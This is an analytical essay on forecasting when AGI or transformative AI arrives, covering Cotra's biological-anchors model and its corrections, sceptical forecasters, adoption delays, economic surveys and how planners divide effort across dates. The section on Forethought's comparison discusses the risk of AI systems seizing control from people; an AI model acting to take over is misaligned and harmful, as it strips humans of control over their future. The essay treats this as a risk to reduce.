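People with different beliefs about AI plan for the middle of the century. Some think today's systems lack something that will take decades to develop. Others expect very capable AI soon but think firms and governments will need a generation to reorganise around it. A pension fund plans for 2050 because it will be paying pensions then. People who want governments to hold AI back may name a late date as a goal.

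News about AI should affect these planners differently. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed directly challenges the view that an essential ability is decades away. It matters less to someone who expects slow adoption, and the pension fund has to plan for 2050 whenever AGI arrives.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast of a date near 2050 comes from a draft report Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. She was forecasting transformative AI, which she defined in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster. The economy would grow about 32% a year, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

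Cotra assumed that AI mainly lacked computing power. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that this let her replace one very hard question with two easier ones: how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford that much.

Nobody knew how much computation it would take, so she used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. The answer depends on what counts as training. One person's brain performs about 10²⁷ operations from birth to age 32, which she raised to 10²⁸, partly because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency. She estimated that all nervous systems since the first neurons have performed about 10⁴¹ operations, assuming that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a tiny worm.

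For her other estimates, Cotra started from the brain's processing speed and estimated how much data a network that powerful would need. This depends on how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the system has made it better or worse. That takes almost no time for a system that predicts the next word, but it might take years for one that runs a company. Cotra considered short, medium and long delays, and thought the length of the delay was the largest uncertainty in the forecast. She also considered a network with only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. She gave these anchors a combined weight of 90% and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

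To answer the second question, she extended three trends. The price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, better methods would halve the amount of computation needed every two to three years, and after 2025 spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country. Together, these trends would multiply the computation a developer could afford, measured in terms of 2020 methods, by about 2.5 a year.

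A short calculation shows why the answer was close to 2050. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. The middle of Cotra's weighted range is near the medium-wait estimate of 3 × 10³⁴, which is 300 billion times as much:

years needed = log(300 billion) / log(2.5) ≈ 29

Her full model assumes faster growth before 2025 and limits on the trends later. It gave transformative AI an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

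### One bad input

Much of this has held up well. The Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits Cotra with seeing that progress would come from ever larger amounts of computation, and with roughly predicting how much companies would spend. But Cotra had expected the effective amount of computation to grow 3.6 times a year, and it grew 10.7 times. (Her 3.6 is higher than the 2.5 above, probably because it includes the rapid build-up she expected before 2025.)

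Most of the error was in the estimate of how fast methods improve. Cotra wrote that she spent less time on this input than on any other. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She lowered this to about 1.3 because she thought progress would be slower on a broad task than on a narrow test that researchers could aim at directly. The real figure for leading AI systems was about 3. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to discover.

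With growth of 10.7 times a year, the calculation above takes 11 years instead of 29 and ends in 2031. In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median to 2043. In 2025, John Crox formally corrected Davidson's version by using the measured growth rates and got 2030, close to the 2031 date above.

The table gives the result of the short calculation for each anchor. In the last column, growth is assumed to stay at the faster rate until mid-2030 and then fall to Cotra's long-run rate. Neither column includes her limits on spending.

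| What the training is compared with | Weight | Operations needed | Affordable at Cotra's long-run rate | Affordable with faster growth until 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human life to the age of 32 | 5% | 10²⁸ | 2033 | 2025 |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 15% | 10³² | 2043 | 2029 |
| Network with the genome's number of parameters | 10% | 10³³ | 2046 | 2030 |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2050 | 2034 |
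| Brain-sized network, feedback after weeks or years | 20% | 10³⁷ | 2056 | 2040 |
| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2066 | 2050 |

A forecaster using this method can now get 2050 only by assuming that training a transformative system takes about as much computation as all of evolution, or that growth in computing power will soon fall well below what Cotra assumed. This doesn't make 2030 a safe answer, because the anchors were always guesses, and a model whose most important input had to be corrected after five years could have other faults.

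Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had a more general objection to Cotra's date. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would work hard to find better ones and probably succeed before then. The completely new approach he had in mind hasn't appeared, because the existing one improved so quickly. But his argument still applies to any late date based on extending present methods for decades.

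### How Cotra's own view moved

Cotra has revised her forecast several times, and the milestone has changed along with the date.

| When | Milestone | Her view |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Transformative AI | Median of 2050 |
| August 2022 | Transformative AI | Median of 2040, with about a 15% chance by 2030 |
| October 2025 | Top-expert-dominating AI | Early 2030s |
| March 2026 | Full automation of AI research | About 10% by the end of 2026, and much more likely within three to five years |
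| November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year on a naive extrapolation, if the present acceleration compounds |

Stein-Perlman (2022) told other forecasters about the first revision in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. A commenter asked him to add the 15% chance of TAI by 2030 to the title, so that nobody would think the world was safe until 2040.

The most important reason she gave for that revision was that she now thought a less capable system could be transformative. In 2020 she thought such a system would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the rest would follow quickly. So a good part of the ten-year change came from requiring less of the first transformative system, though she still described its effect on the world in the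 same way.

Ajeya Cotra's 2022 forecast gave transformative AI a 35% chance of arriving by 2036 and 50% by 2040, but only 60% by 2050, because she expected the spending boom to end. On those numbers, if it had not arrived by 2040, it would have a one-in-five chance of arriving in the next ten years.

By October 2025 she was telling Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that she expected AI better than the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. She had been the most prominent source of the 2050 date, and she stopped believing in it before METR published anything about Anthropic.

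### Forecasters who expected a longer wait

In 2025, Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, gave 2045 as his median date for the full automation of remote work. He thinks that AI still needs several major abilities, such as working reliably over long periods, and that developing each one may take a large increase in computing power. He also doubts that automated researchers could get far without more computing power for their experiments.

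Erdil expects a long wait and then, quite possibly, a very fast change. His forecast doesn't depend on slow adoption. In a 2024 review, he and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive economic growth by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

One of his earlier expectations has already proved wrong. In a 2023 discussion of AI timelines, he described a typical future in which individual AI companies might earn something like $30 billion a year after ten years. Todd put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July 2026, so at least one of them was earning $50 billion or more, about seven years early. This error is more serious for him than a wrong guess about a benchmark, because people who expect a long wait often argue that benchmark scores aren't turning into paid work. Some of that growth had already happened when he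 gave the 2045 date, so he had presumably allowed for part of it.

In 2023, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on AI alignment, gave a much later median of around 2075. He put the chance of AGI at 3–10% within about 10 to 15 years, with a further 40–45% over the following 45 years. He also set a high standard for AGI, defining it as something that affects the world the way humanity does, by working out how to work things out and then using what it learns to build powerful tools.

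He thinks AGI needs several major new ideas about intelligence, comparable to the idea of probability. Such ideas come from a few exceptional thinkers, often one after another, so a hundred times as much money doesn't produce them a hundred times as fast. This is a good reply to the argument that AGI is likely while inputs are growing quickly, because that argument works only if all the necessary inputs are growing. He also rejects the argument that AGI must be close because nobody can see an obstacle. Similarly, seeing no reason for a bridge to fall isn't enough to make it stand, because engineers have to work out how to hold it up.

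Benson-Tilsen expected language models to have fixed concepts that they can recombine but can't rework to fit a new situation the way people can. He says that when a model does something impressive, people should conclude partly that the model is more intelligent than they thought and partly that the task needed less intelligence.

That second conclusion is sometimes right, as it was for chess, but it gets harder to defend as the tasks get harder. AI has since solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics and learned to play unfamiliar games without instructions, which is hard to explain if its concepts can't adapt. He could answer that a computer can check both a proof and a game score, and METR's results on tasks that require judgement partly support him. Still, there are far fewer things that a system with fixed concepts supposedly can't do than there were in 2023.

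Some people who expected a longer wait have changed their minds. In 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI's inability to learn on the job would delay its effects. He now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz, who adds that many sceptics remain.

### Slow adoption

Even if AI that outperforms top experts arrives in 2028, anyone who expects the economy to take about twenty years to absorb it still has good reason to plan for 2050.

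The usual precedent is the electrification of American factories, where Sarma and colleagues report a gap of two to four decades between first adoption and productivity gains across the sector. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Many owners first replaced only the engine with an electric motor, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came later, when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in cheaper single-storey buildings. But this often required a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap an old one that still made money.

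Other technologies have also spread slowly. In a 2010 study, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found that countries adopted technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence of long delays. But Comin and Hobijn also found that newer technologies spread faster than older ones, so the average is a poor guide to AI.

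Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan made the current version of this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think changes in people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and a firm that reorganises itself around AI depends on both kinds of task. Another record on a programming test would therefore do little to change their minds, but large firms rebuilding themselves around AI within two or three years would be much better evidence against their view.

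However, software spreads faster than machinery, and capable AI could help with its own adoption. Unlike an electric motor, an AI could plan the new workflow, rewrite the old software and train the staff. If an established firm still wouldn't change, a new competitor could start with AI doing most of the work.

Capable AI would do less to shorten delays caused by regulators, who may want to follow patients for several years before they let AI prescribe drugs. So adoption may be very uneven, with software firms changing in a year or two and hospitals in twenty.

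Adoption may matter least inside AI companies, where many people expect the greatest effect. A company that automates its own research is both the developer and the customer, and it needs nobody else's approval. Someone who expects the decisive change to happen there can accept David's findings about factories and still plan for 2030.

### What forecasters expect the economy to look like

Karger and colleagues tried to separate beliefs about AI's abilities from beliefs about its economic effects. For a working paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago in March 2026, they surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Respondents forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, first without assuming anything about AI and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

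The scenarios resemble LEAP's. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The survey counted AI as able to do something only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today, although respondents could assume that law or custom would delay its use.

The expert groups forecast surprisingly mild effects in the rapid scenario. They expected annual growth to rise to around 4%, compared with the median respondent's overall forecast of 2.5%. They expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall, or some 10 million lost jobs. Economists, taken separately, expected growth of 3.5% and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth. In America, growth was as fast after the Second World War, labour-force participation was as low before women joined the workforce in large numbers,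 and wealth was as unequal before the war.

LEAP's panel gave a slightly higher figure a few months later. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* expected 5% growth in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%.

Compounding makes the difference between these growth rates and the one in Cotra's definition of transformative AI very large. The table shows how large an economy would be after 24 years of growth at a constant rate.

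| Growth per year | Size after 24 years (now = 1) |
|---|---|
| 2%, the recent trend | 1.6 |
| 4%, the Chicago Fed paper's rapid scenario | 2.6 |
| 5%, LEAP's rapid scenario | 3.2 |
| 10%, LEAP's one-in-ten case | 9.8 |
| 32%, Cotra's transformative AI | Nearly 800 |

So the typical expert in these surveys thinks AI could outperform people at most tasks in 2030 and still not be transformative in Cotra's sense by 2050. Two people who accept all of that expert's views could plan for dates more than twenty years apart if one defines AGI by ability and the other by its effect on growth.

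Karger and colleagues also calculated that most of the disagreement about the long-run economy comes from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about how soon such AI will exist. Better evidence about AI progress would therefore leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

Cotra described both sides of that argument to Wiblin. Economists who expect mild effects point out that growth in the leading economies has stayed near 2% for 100 to 150 years, through electricity, radio, computers and the internet. They think new technology keeps growth from falling below 2%, and that AI will do the same. People who expect larger effects point out that growth may have been around 0.1% a year in 3000 BC, so it has already risen at least tenfold. They think it rose because more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported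 more people. If AI and robots can do everything needed to make more AI and robots, a similar loop could run much faster than one that depends on human reproduction.

The figures for ancient economies are mostly guesswork, but few dispute that the Industrial Revolution raised growth from well below 1% to about 2%. The record since then is solid, but every technology in it still needed people to do most of the work, and the machines in the rapid scenario would not. If machines were as cheap and reliable as people at most tasks, a country could add to its workforce as fast as it could build chips and robots, and 4% would be a strangely low forecast. Some respondents may have had trouble taking the scenario literally. Others cited adoption delays and infrastructure shortages, which are better reasons for a low number.

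GDP may also be a poor measure of the change. One commenter on the interview pointed out that when AI makes something almost free, as it has with many kinds of pictures, it nearly disappears from GDP even though people have far more of it. People may then spend more of their money on things AI can't make more of, such as a house with the best view. A growth rate of 4% could therefore greatly understate how much people's lives change.

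### Plans that have to last until 2050

Some decisions have consequences in 2050 whatever anyone believes about AI. A child who starts school at five in 2026 will be 29 in 2050, with most of a working life still to come. A worker who joins a pension scheme in 2026 at 22 will be 46 in 2050 and still paying in. A power station that opens in 2030 may run for forty years or more. People who plan schools, pensions and power stations need to know what the world will be like in 2050, and AGI could arrive at any time before then.

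The surveys are useful here because they give forecasts for 2050 itself. For example, if workforce participation falls from 62% to 55%, a pension scheme that pays today's pensioners out of today's wages needs average wages to be about 13% higher (62 divided by 55) to collect the same contributions per adult. That is easy if wages keep up with an economy 2.6 times its present size. But if most of the gains go to people who own shares in AI companies, the scheme could run short of money even though the country is very rich. The scheme might also have to pay pensions for longer, because LEAP's median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 with rapid AI progress, compared with 85 if progress is slow. Its trustees should worry at least as much about who receives the income from AI as about when AGI arrives.

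The economist Anton Korinek offers a way to plan without choosing one date. He defines AGI as AI that can do every task people can do, and considers one scenario in which it arrives in five years and another in which it takes twenty. He began using these scenarios in 2023, which put the dates at 2028 and 2043. He compares both with a third scenario in which AI resembles earlier technologies and never reaches AGI.

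In the model behind the scenarios, work consists of tasks that range from simple to complex, and machines take over increasingly complex ones. Automation pushes wages down because more workers compete for the remaining tasks, while investment pushes wages up by giving each worker more machinery. Wages can keep rising for a long time if automation is slow enough, but they collapse once machines can do every task. Karger and colleagues cite work by Korinek in which productivity then grows by more than 18% a year while workers' pay collapses unless governments redistribute income.

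A planner can compare the 2030 and 2050 scenarios to find out which decisions depend on the date. A country that pays for pensions out of wages eventually has the same problem in both, so it has reason to look for another source of money before forecasters agree. A ten-year training programme for accountants, however, may be worthwhile if AGI is twenty years away and is probably wasted if it is five. Comparing the scenarios doesn't show how likely either date is, and a planner who gives both equal attention has made a judgement about that without noticing.

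### A date that governments choose

Governments could also choose to delay AGI. In *AI 2040*, a deal that the United States and China make in 2029 delays superintelligence by ten years. As AI Futures Project describes the deal, AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and the two governments enter a standoff of "mutually assured compute destruction". *AI 2040* recommends the deal but presents its consequences as a prediction, so critics can fairly test that prediction against what they know about governments, companies and AI.

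The scenario's 2040 date applies only to superintelligence. Rodriguez and Cox say development pauses at top-expert-dominating AI in the mid-2030s. According to a reader who quoted AI Futures Project, the scenario's economic model has world output growing about 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year, even with strict limits on AI and robots. A labour ministry that postponed its plans until 2040 because of the title would miss nearly all of the change the scenario describes.

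Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give this plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo thinks there would still be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe if it did. Verification looks manageable, because about 99% of the computing power that matters sits in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect, and the verification hardware would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre. The politics look harder. One reader doubted that leaders would come to see AI as a race to superintelligence by 2028, and thought that a government that did would be more likely to seize the AI companies than to leave them in private hands.

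Governments could also delay AI without a grand agreement. They already restrict nuclear power and human cloning, and chip factories would be relatively easy to control because they are expensive and few. Most of the forecasts used to support planning for 2030 deliberately leave out such action, so twenty years of regulation could move AGI to 2050 without proving them wrong. Planning for 2050 on these grounds relies on a forecast about politics, so treaties and laws would be more useful evidence than AI test scores.

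### Always twenty years away

According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasters have tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were asked. A date around 2050 fits that pattern, since it is about 24 years away in December 2026, and this is another reason to be suspicious of it.

The best-known evidence is *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), for which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third of them fell in that range, which is a real cluster, but well over half fell outside it. The sample is also small for six decades. It is far from random, because it contains only people who cared enough to publish a date, and someone who expects AI in 150 years has little reason to publish one. The predictions come from computer scientists, writers and others, who didn't all mean the same thing by human-level AI.

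A forecast that always puts AGI the same number of years away can be reasonable too. Suppose AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in each year that begins without it. The median arrival date is then always 20 years ahead, and a sensible forecaster postpones it by a year for every year that passes without AGI. Repeated postponements therefore don't by themselves show that forecasters were careless.

Recent forecasts don't fit the pattern well. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected HLMI in 45 years, and those surveyed in 2023 expected it in 24. Cotra's median was 30 years away in 2020 and 18 in 2022, and by late 2025 she expected top-expert-dominating AI in well under ten. The predicted dates stayed the same or moved earlier, whereas they would have moved later if AGI were always forecast at a fixed distance. Erdil's 20 years and the roughly 24 years in LEAP's headline date fall inside the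 range, but that doesn't show that either forecast is wrong, since both rest on stated reasons that people can check.

Habit is more dangerous when a planner has no such reasons. A date 20 or 25 years away makes the subject worth discussing without requiring anyone to act in this year's budget. Ord told Wiblin that broad uncertainty doesn't entitle anyone to choose the most convenient timeline. A ministry can check itself by looking up the date it used five years ago. If that date was 2045 and is now 2050, and nobody can name the evidence for the change, the ministry has probably been choosing dates because they are comfortably far away.

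## Dividing effort between early and late dates

A planner who doesn't trust any single date still has to decide what to start this year. For each project, she can ask how likely AGI is to arrive in a given year, and how much good the project would do if it did. That second quantity is the project's leverage at that date. The project's expected value is the sum, over the years, of the two multiplied together:

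value = Σ P(AGI arrives in year *t*) × leverage in year *t*

The sum excludes years within the project's lead time, which is the time between starting work and having an effect. A ten-year training programme that starts now scores nothing if AGI arrives before the end of 2036.

A less likely arrival date can deserve more effort than the most likely one. If work does five times as much good when AGI arrives in 2028 as when it arrives in the 2040s, 2028 deserves more attention even if its probability is 10% and that of the 2040s is 30%.

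### A book that takes five years

In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord recalls that after publishing *The Precipice*, a book about the largest risks to humanity, he thought it was too late to write another because transformative AI might arrive first. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, since the author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication, and then give people a year or more to act on it. Ord later put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so another book would keep 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He would regret the lost years if AI came first, but *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists as a common mistake choosing a plan to minimise regret when another would do more good.

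More generally, if *F* is the chance that the milestone arrives within the project's lead time, the slow project beats one with an immediate effect when its benefit is more than 1/(1 − *F*) times as large. With *F* at 20%, that threshold is only 1.25 times. Ord thinks that a person's best option is often several times better than the next. Even so, he guesses that an option taking five to ten years would remain the best only about half the time once people allow for AI. One reason is that few people work on AI safety now, so immediate work may count for more than later work. The 80% figure leaves this out. It also gives a book that takes effect a month before transformative AI the same value as one with ten years to spread.

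Ord's 20% is for transformative AI. Suppose instead that the book is advice for AI companies on supervising automated research, so it is useless once a Superhuman AI Researcher exists. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought one would probably exist in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown. The first row of the table uses invented round figures consistent with their view. The last row uses LEAP's definition of AGI, and the panel's answers imply roughly a 20% chance of that by 2039. If the chance rises in a straight line from zero in May 2026, it reaches about 9% by the end of 2031. Instead of the book, the writer could spend six months on a set of articles that would do 40% as much good if both were in time.

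| Milestone that makes the work useless | Chance within six months | Chance within five years | Value of the articles | Value of the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | 20% | 80% | 32 | 20 |
| Transformative AI (Ord) | 2% | 20% | 39 | 80 |
| AGI as LEAP defines it | 1% | 9% | 40 | 91 |

The writer should choose the articles in the first row and the book in the other two. Part of the difference comes from using different forecasters, but a single person who expects a long gap between these milestones would face the same choice.

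The milestone a person plans around has to be the event after which their work can no longer help. Ord told Wiblin that he forecasts transformative AI to learn the deadline for having an impact. A book about paying for pensions in an automated economy has a different deadline, because it would lose little value when an AI company automated its own research, and might then find many more readers.

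### Whether to narrow Ord's broad timelines

Ord's forecast has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval that runs from 3 to 100 years away. He calls this having broad timelines and thinks everyone's forecast should be roughly this broad. His main argument is that well-informed people disagree by decades, so anyone with a narrow forecast must think it very unlikely that the others understand the question better. These people also come from different fields, and no one person is in a good position to judge all their evidence. Most of them don't hold narrow forecasts either. In the leading forecasts that Epoch AI summarised in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

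A planner with such a wide forecast has to allow for the world changing a lot. Ord suggests that by 2035 other companies may lead, American export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry, and double-digit unemployment may have changed what voters want done about AI. He advises people to be wary of plans that depend on the details of today's politics, and of giving up their principles to please whoever is in charge now.

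In July 2026 his median was still 2038, though he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months. Four months later, METR reported that progress at Anthropic had almost doubled in speed and guessed that AI caused most of the increase.

How far this should move Ord's forecast depends on how much more likely the finding was if transformative AI is coming by 2031 than if it is coming later. If it was four times as likely, Ord's odds of one to four for arrival by 2031 become even, and the median moves from 2038 to 2031. If it was twice as likely, the chance of arrival by 2031 rises from one in five to one in three. The forecast stays wide in both cases, because even the larger ratio cuts the chance of a wait of more than a century only from 10% to about 6%. This assumes the finding was equally likely whether transformative AI is coming in 2045 or 2130.

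There are good reasons to use a fairly large ratio. Ord had doubted that AI would set off an explosion of progress by improving itself, and a measured speed-up is directly relevant to that doubt. His argument from disagreement is also weaker now, because the people who expected slow progress in AI's abilities have mostly been wrong over the past two years. A planner can still respect their views on how fast the economy will change while giving their dates less weight than before.

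However, Ord's milestone requires science and technology as a whole to advance twice as fast, whereas METR studied AI research at one company. He also thinks a brilliant system would start work with as little experience as a new graduate, and might need between six months and 20 years to reach senior level, depending on the job. In a separate review recorded in July, Wiblin listed the nature of the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The best attempts to measure that gap were still odd experiments, such as simulated vending machines and a real café and shop managed by AI. METR's November results on tasks that require judgement didn't settle the question.

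Forecasters who widen a forecast to allow for the unknown can move it in the wrong direction. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Brendan Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. METR's finding then suggested that the model had underestimated the pace of progress.

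On balance, a planner who shared Ord's forecast in early 2026 should now put the chance of AGI by 2031 well above 20% and only slightly lower the chance of a very long wait. If the chance by 2031 is 50%, the five-year book keeps half its value, so it has to be twice as good as the immediate alternative to be equally worthwhile.

### Forethought's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

The book calculation assumed that finished work does the same amount of good at every date. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, asks how leverage changes if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They consider effects on the very long-term future, which they calculate in two ways:

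effect of preventing a takeover = reduction in risk × value of a future without a takeover

effect of improving the future = increase in its value × chance of avoiding a takeover

A takeover here means that AI systems seize control from people. Arguments about leverage often consider only the reduction in risk. Taylor and MacAskill mainly argue that the other factor in each product also depends on the date.

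Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the value of a future without a takeover by considering four other ways it could go badly wrong. In the table, Taylor's figure comes before the slash and MacAskill's after it. Each chance is conditional on success in the rows above.

| Chance of avoiding the problem | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people control nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
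| Another global catastrophe, such as a war or pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Too few people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People fix their values too early, or can't strike good bargains | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| **All four multiplied** | **0.21 / 0.044** | **0.27 / 0.068** | **0.16 / 0.042** |

Taylor is about five times as hopeful as MacAskill about the early date, but they broadly agree on the ratios. Both think the future is worth more with arrival in 2035 than in 2027, by about 30% in Taylor's estimate and 50% in MacAskill's. (The note gives Taylor's total for 2045 as 0.14, but her four figures multiply to 0.16. This correction reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 in her estimate from about 90% to 75%.)

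The middle date comes out best because later arrival has both a benefit and a drawback. It probably means slower progress at the critical time, which gives institutions more warning and more help from AI that people can still control. But it also makes China more likely to lead. Taylor and MacAskill both put the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China gains a decisive advantage, and MacAskill puts it at 10–20% if the United States does. Someone who sees less difference in risk between the two countries would have much less reason to prefer 2035 to 2045.

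Taylor and MacAskill put little trust in the numbers. They write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the early date first.

An advantage of 30–50% is also small enough that other considerations can outweigh it. Suppose someone could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point if AI research is automated in 2035. She has more leverage if it is automated in 2027, provided she could cut the risk in that case by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could do this.

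It advises funders to aim closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well when there is no time to train people. A later date also gives money time to grow. The effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would be 2.4 to 7.5 times as large after nine years. Slower progress might leave a period in which funders can hire large numbers of AI workers that are about as capable as people and still under control. For people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing an AI takeover, Forethought tentatively recommends 2045, because a takeover is less likely if AGI arrives later.

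The note came out in January 2026, almost two years before the end of 2027. Only projects with a lead time of about a year can now help prepare for that date.

### A foundation with two projects

Suppose a foundation is considering two projects to reduce the risk of takeover. One improves safeguards for existing models and has an effect within months. The other trains specialists and takes five years. The probabilities and risk reductions below are invented, and the values of the future are rounded from Forethought's figures and scaled so that 2027 equals 1.

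| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Value of the future | 1 | 1.4 | 0.85 |
| Risk reduction from safeguards, in points | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Risk reduction from training, in points | 0 | 3 | 3 |

safeguards: (0.40 × 3 × 1) + (0.35 × 1.5 × 1.4) + (0.25 × 0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 2.0

training: 0 + (0.35 × 3 × 1.4) + (0.25 × 3 × 0.85) ≈ 2.1

Training comes out slightly ahead. If the chance of the early date rises above about 41%, and the later dates keep the same probabilities relative to each other, safeguards come out ahead instead. One piece of news could therefore change the mind of a researcher choosing between the two as a career.

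The foundation has less reason to switch back and forth, because it can fund both, and the first grants in a field usually do more good than later ones. If the benefit of each project grows with the square root of the money spent on it, the best division is proportional to the squares of the two totals. That gives safeguards 48% of the budget. Their share is 37% if the chance of the early date is 30%, and 61% if it is 50%. So a foundation can disagree strongly with its advisers about dates and still spend most of its money the same way.

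### The case for extra weight on early dates

Some people who work on AI risk think early dates deserve more weight than their probability alone justifies. Few people are preparing for 2027, so each additional person can do more, whereas governments and large charities will probably have joined in by 2035. An early arrival is also likely to be more dangerous, because progress would be faster and institutions less ready, so there would be more risk to reduce. People planning for 2027 also know more about the conditions they are planning for, because the companies, models and laws will be much like today's.

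Work aimed at an early date may also stay more useful if the forecast is wrong. A team that builds safeguards for 2027 can move to other problems if AGI arrives later, but a programme that produces its first specialists in 2032 can't help if AGI arrives in 2027.

This extra leverage can change the foundation's decision. If neglect doubled the effect of safeguards at the early date, from three points to six, safeguards would be the better choice whenever the chance of that date was above about 26%.

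Ord accepts that work on early dates is more concrete and more neglected, and that society is least prepared for them. These are good reasons to favour projects that would still produce something useful if AGI came late, but they don't justify gambles that help only if it comes early, such as staking an organisation's reputation on a firm prediction that AGI will arrive in 2027. A campaign that did this could lose its influence in 2028 if AGI hadn't arrived, with most of its work still to do.

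For governments, the argument is often about whether preparing too early would do more harm than preparing too late. Sarma and colleagues set out both sides. If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and found a government unprepared, the harm could be severe and obvious. If it arrived in 2050, the government would have built testing laboratories and trained technical staff early, but the laboratories and staff would still have been useful. On the other side, premature regulation can protect large companies from small rivals and hold back defensive uses of AI. It can also deter inventions, and nobody can count the ones that were never pursued. People can also use the possibility of a catastrophe to justify almost any amount of spending.

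Each side is right about some measures. A government can build a testing laboratory on fairly weak evidence of early arrival because it loses little if the evidence is wrong. It should have stronger evidence before it passes a costly rule that would be hard to repeal. Ord thinks governments still do too little to prepare for early arrival. He also thinks people who specialise in AI risk may be betting on it too heavily, although he admits he can't see all of their work.

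### Letting the decision choose the definition

It is better for a planner to start with her decision and ask what event would make it necessary, or too late, to act. If she starts by choosing a definition of AGI, she may end up with a date that has nothing to do with her decision.

For a security agency, that event is the arrival of the first system with a dangerous ability. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a model that can help design pathogens. The agency therefore needs access to models before their release and staff who can test them. It also has to judge whether the ability changes anything in practice, since an attacker may still lack a laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) describes a policy meeting that included two members of Congress, where participants disagreed about the concept of AGI but broadly agreed that the risks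 don't depend on a single milestone.

A labour ministry can wait for signs that employers are replacing workers with AI before it pays out more in benefits or retrains people, but it has to start building the system to do this earlier. Suppose the laws, money and staff take four years to put in place, and employers take two years to adopt a product widely after it goes on sale. The ministry then has to start two years before the product goes on sale. Sarma and colleagues also warn that displacement could be too sudden for retraining to work. So the ministry should base the timing of benefits and retraining on deployment, but it needs a forecast of AI's abilities to decide when to start preparing.

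Some decisions can be made without predicting when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues think governments should fund AI research and train specialists continuously, because stopping and restarting whenever forecasts change is expensive.

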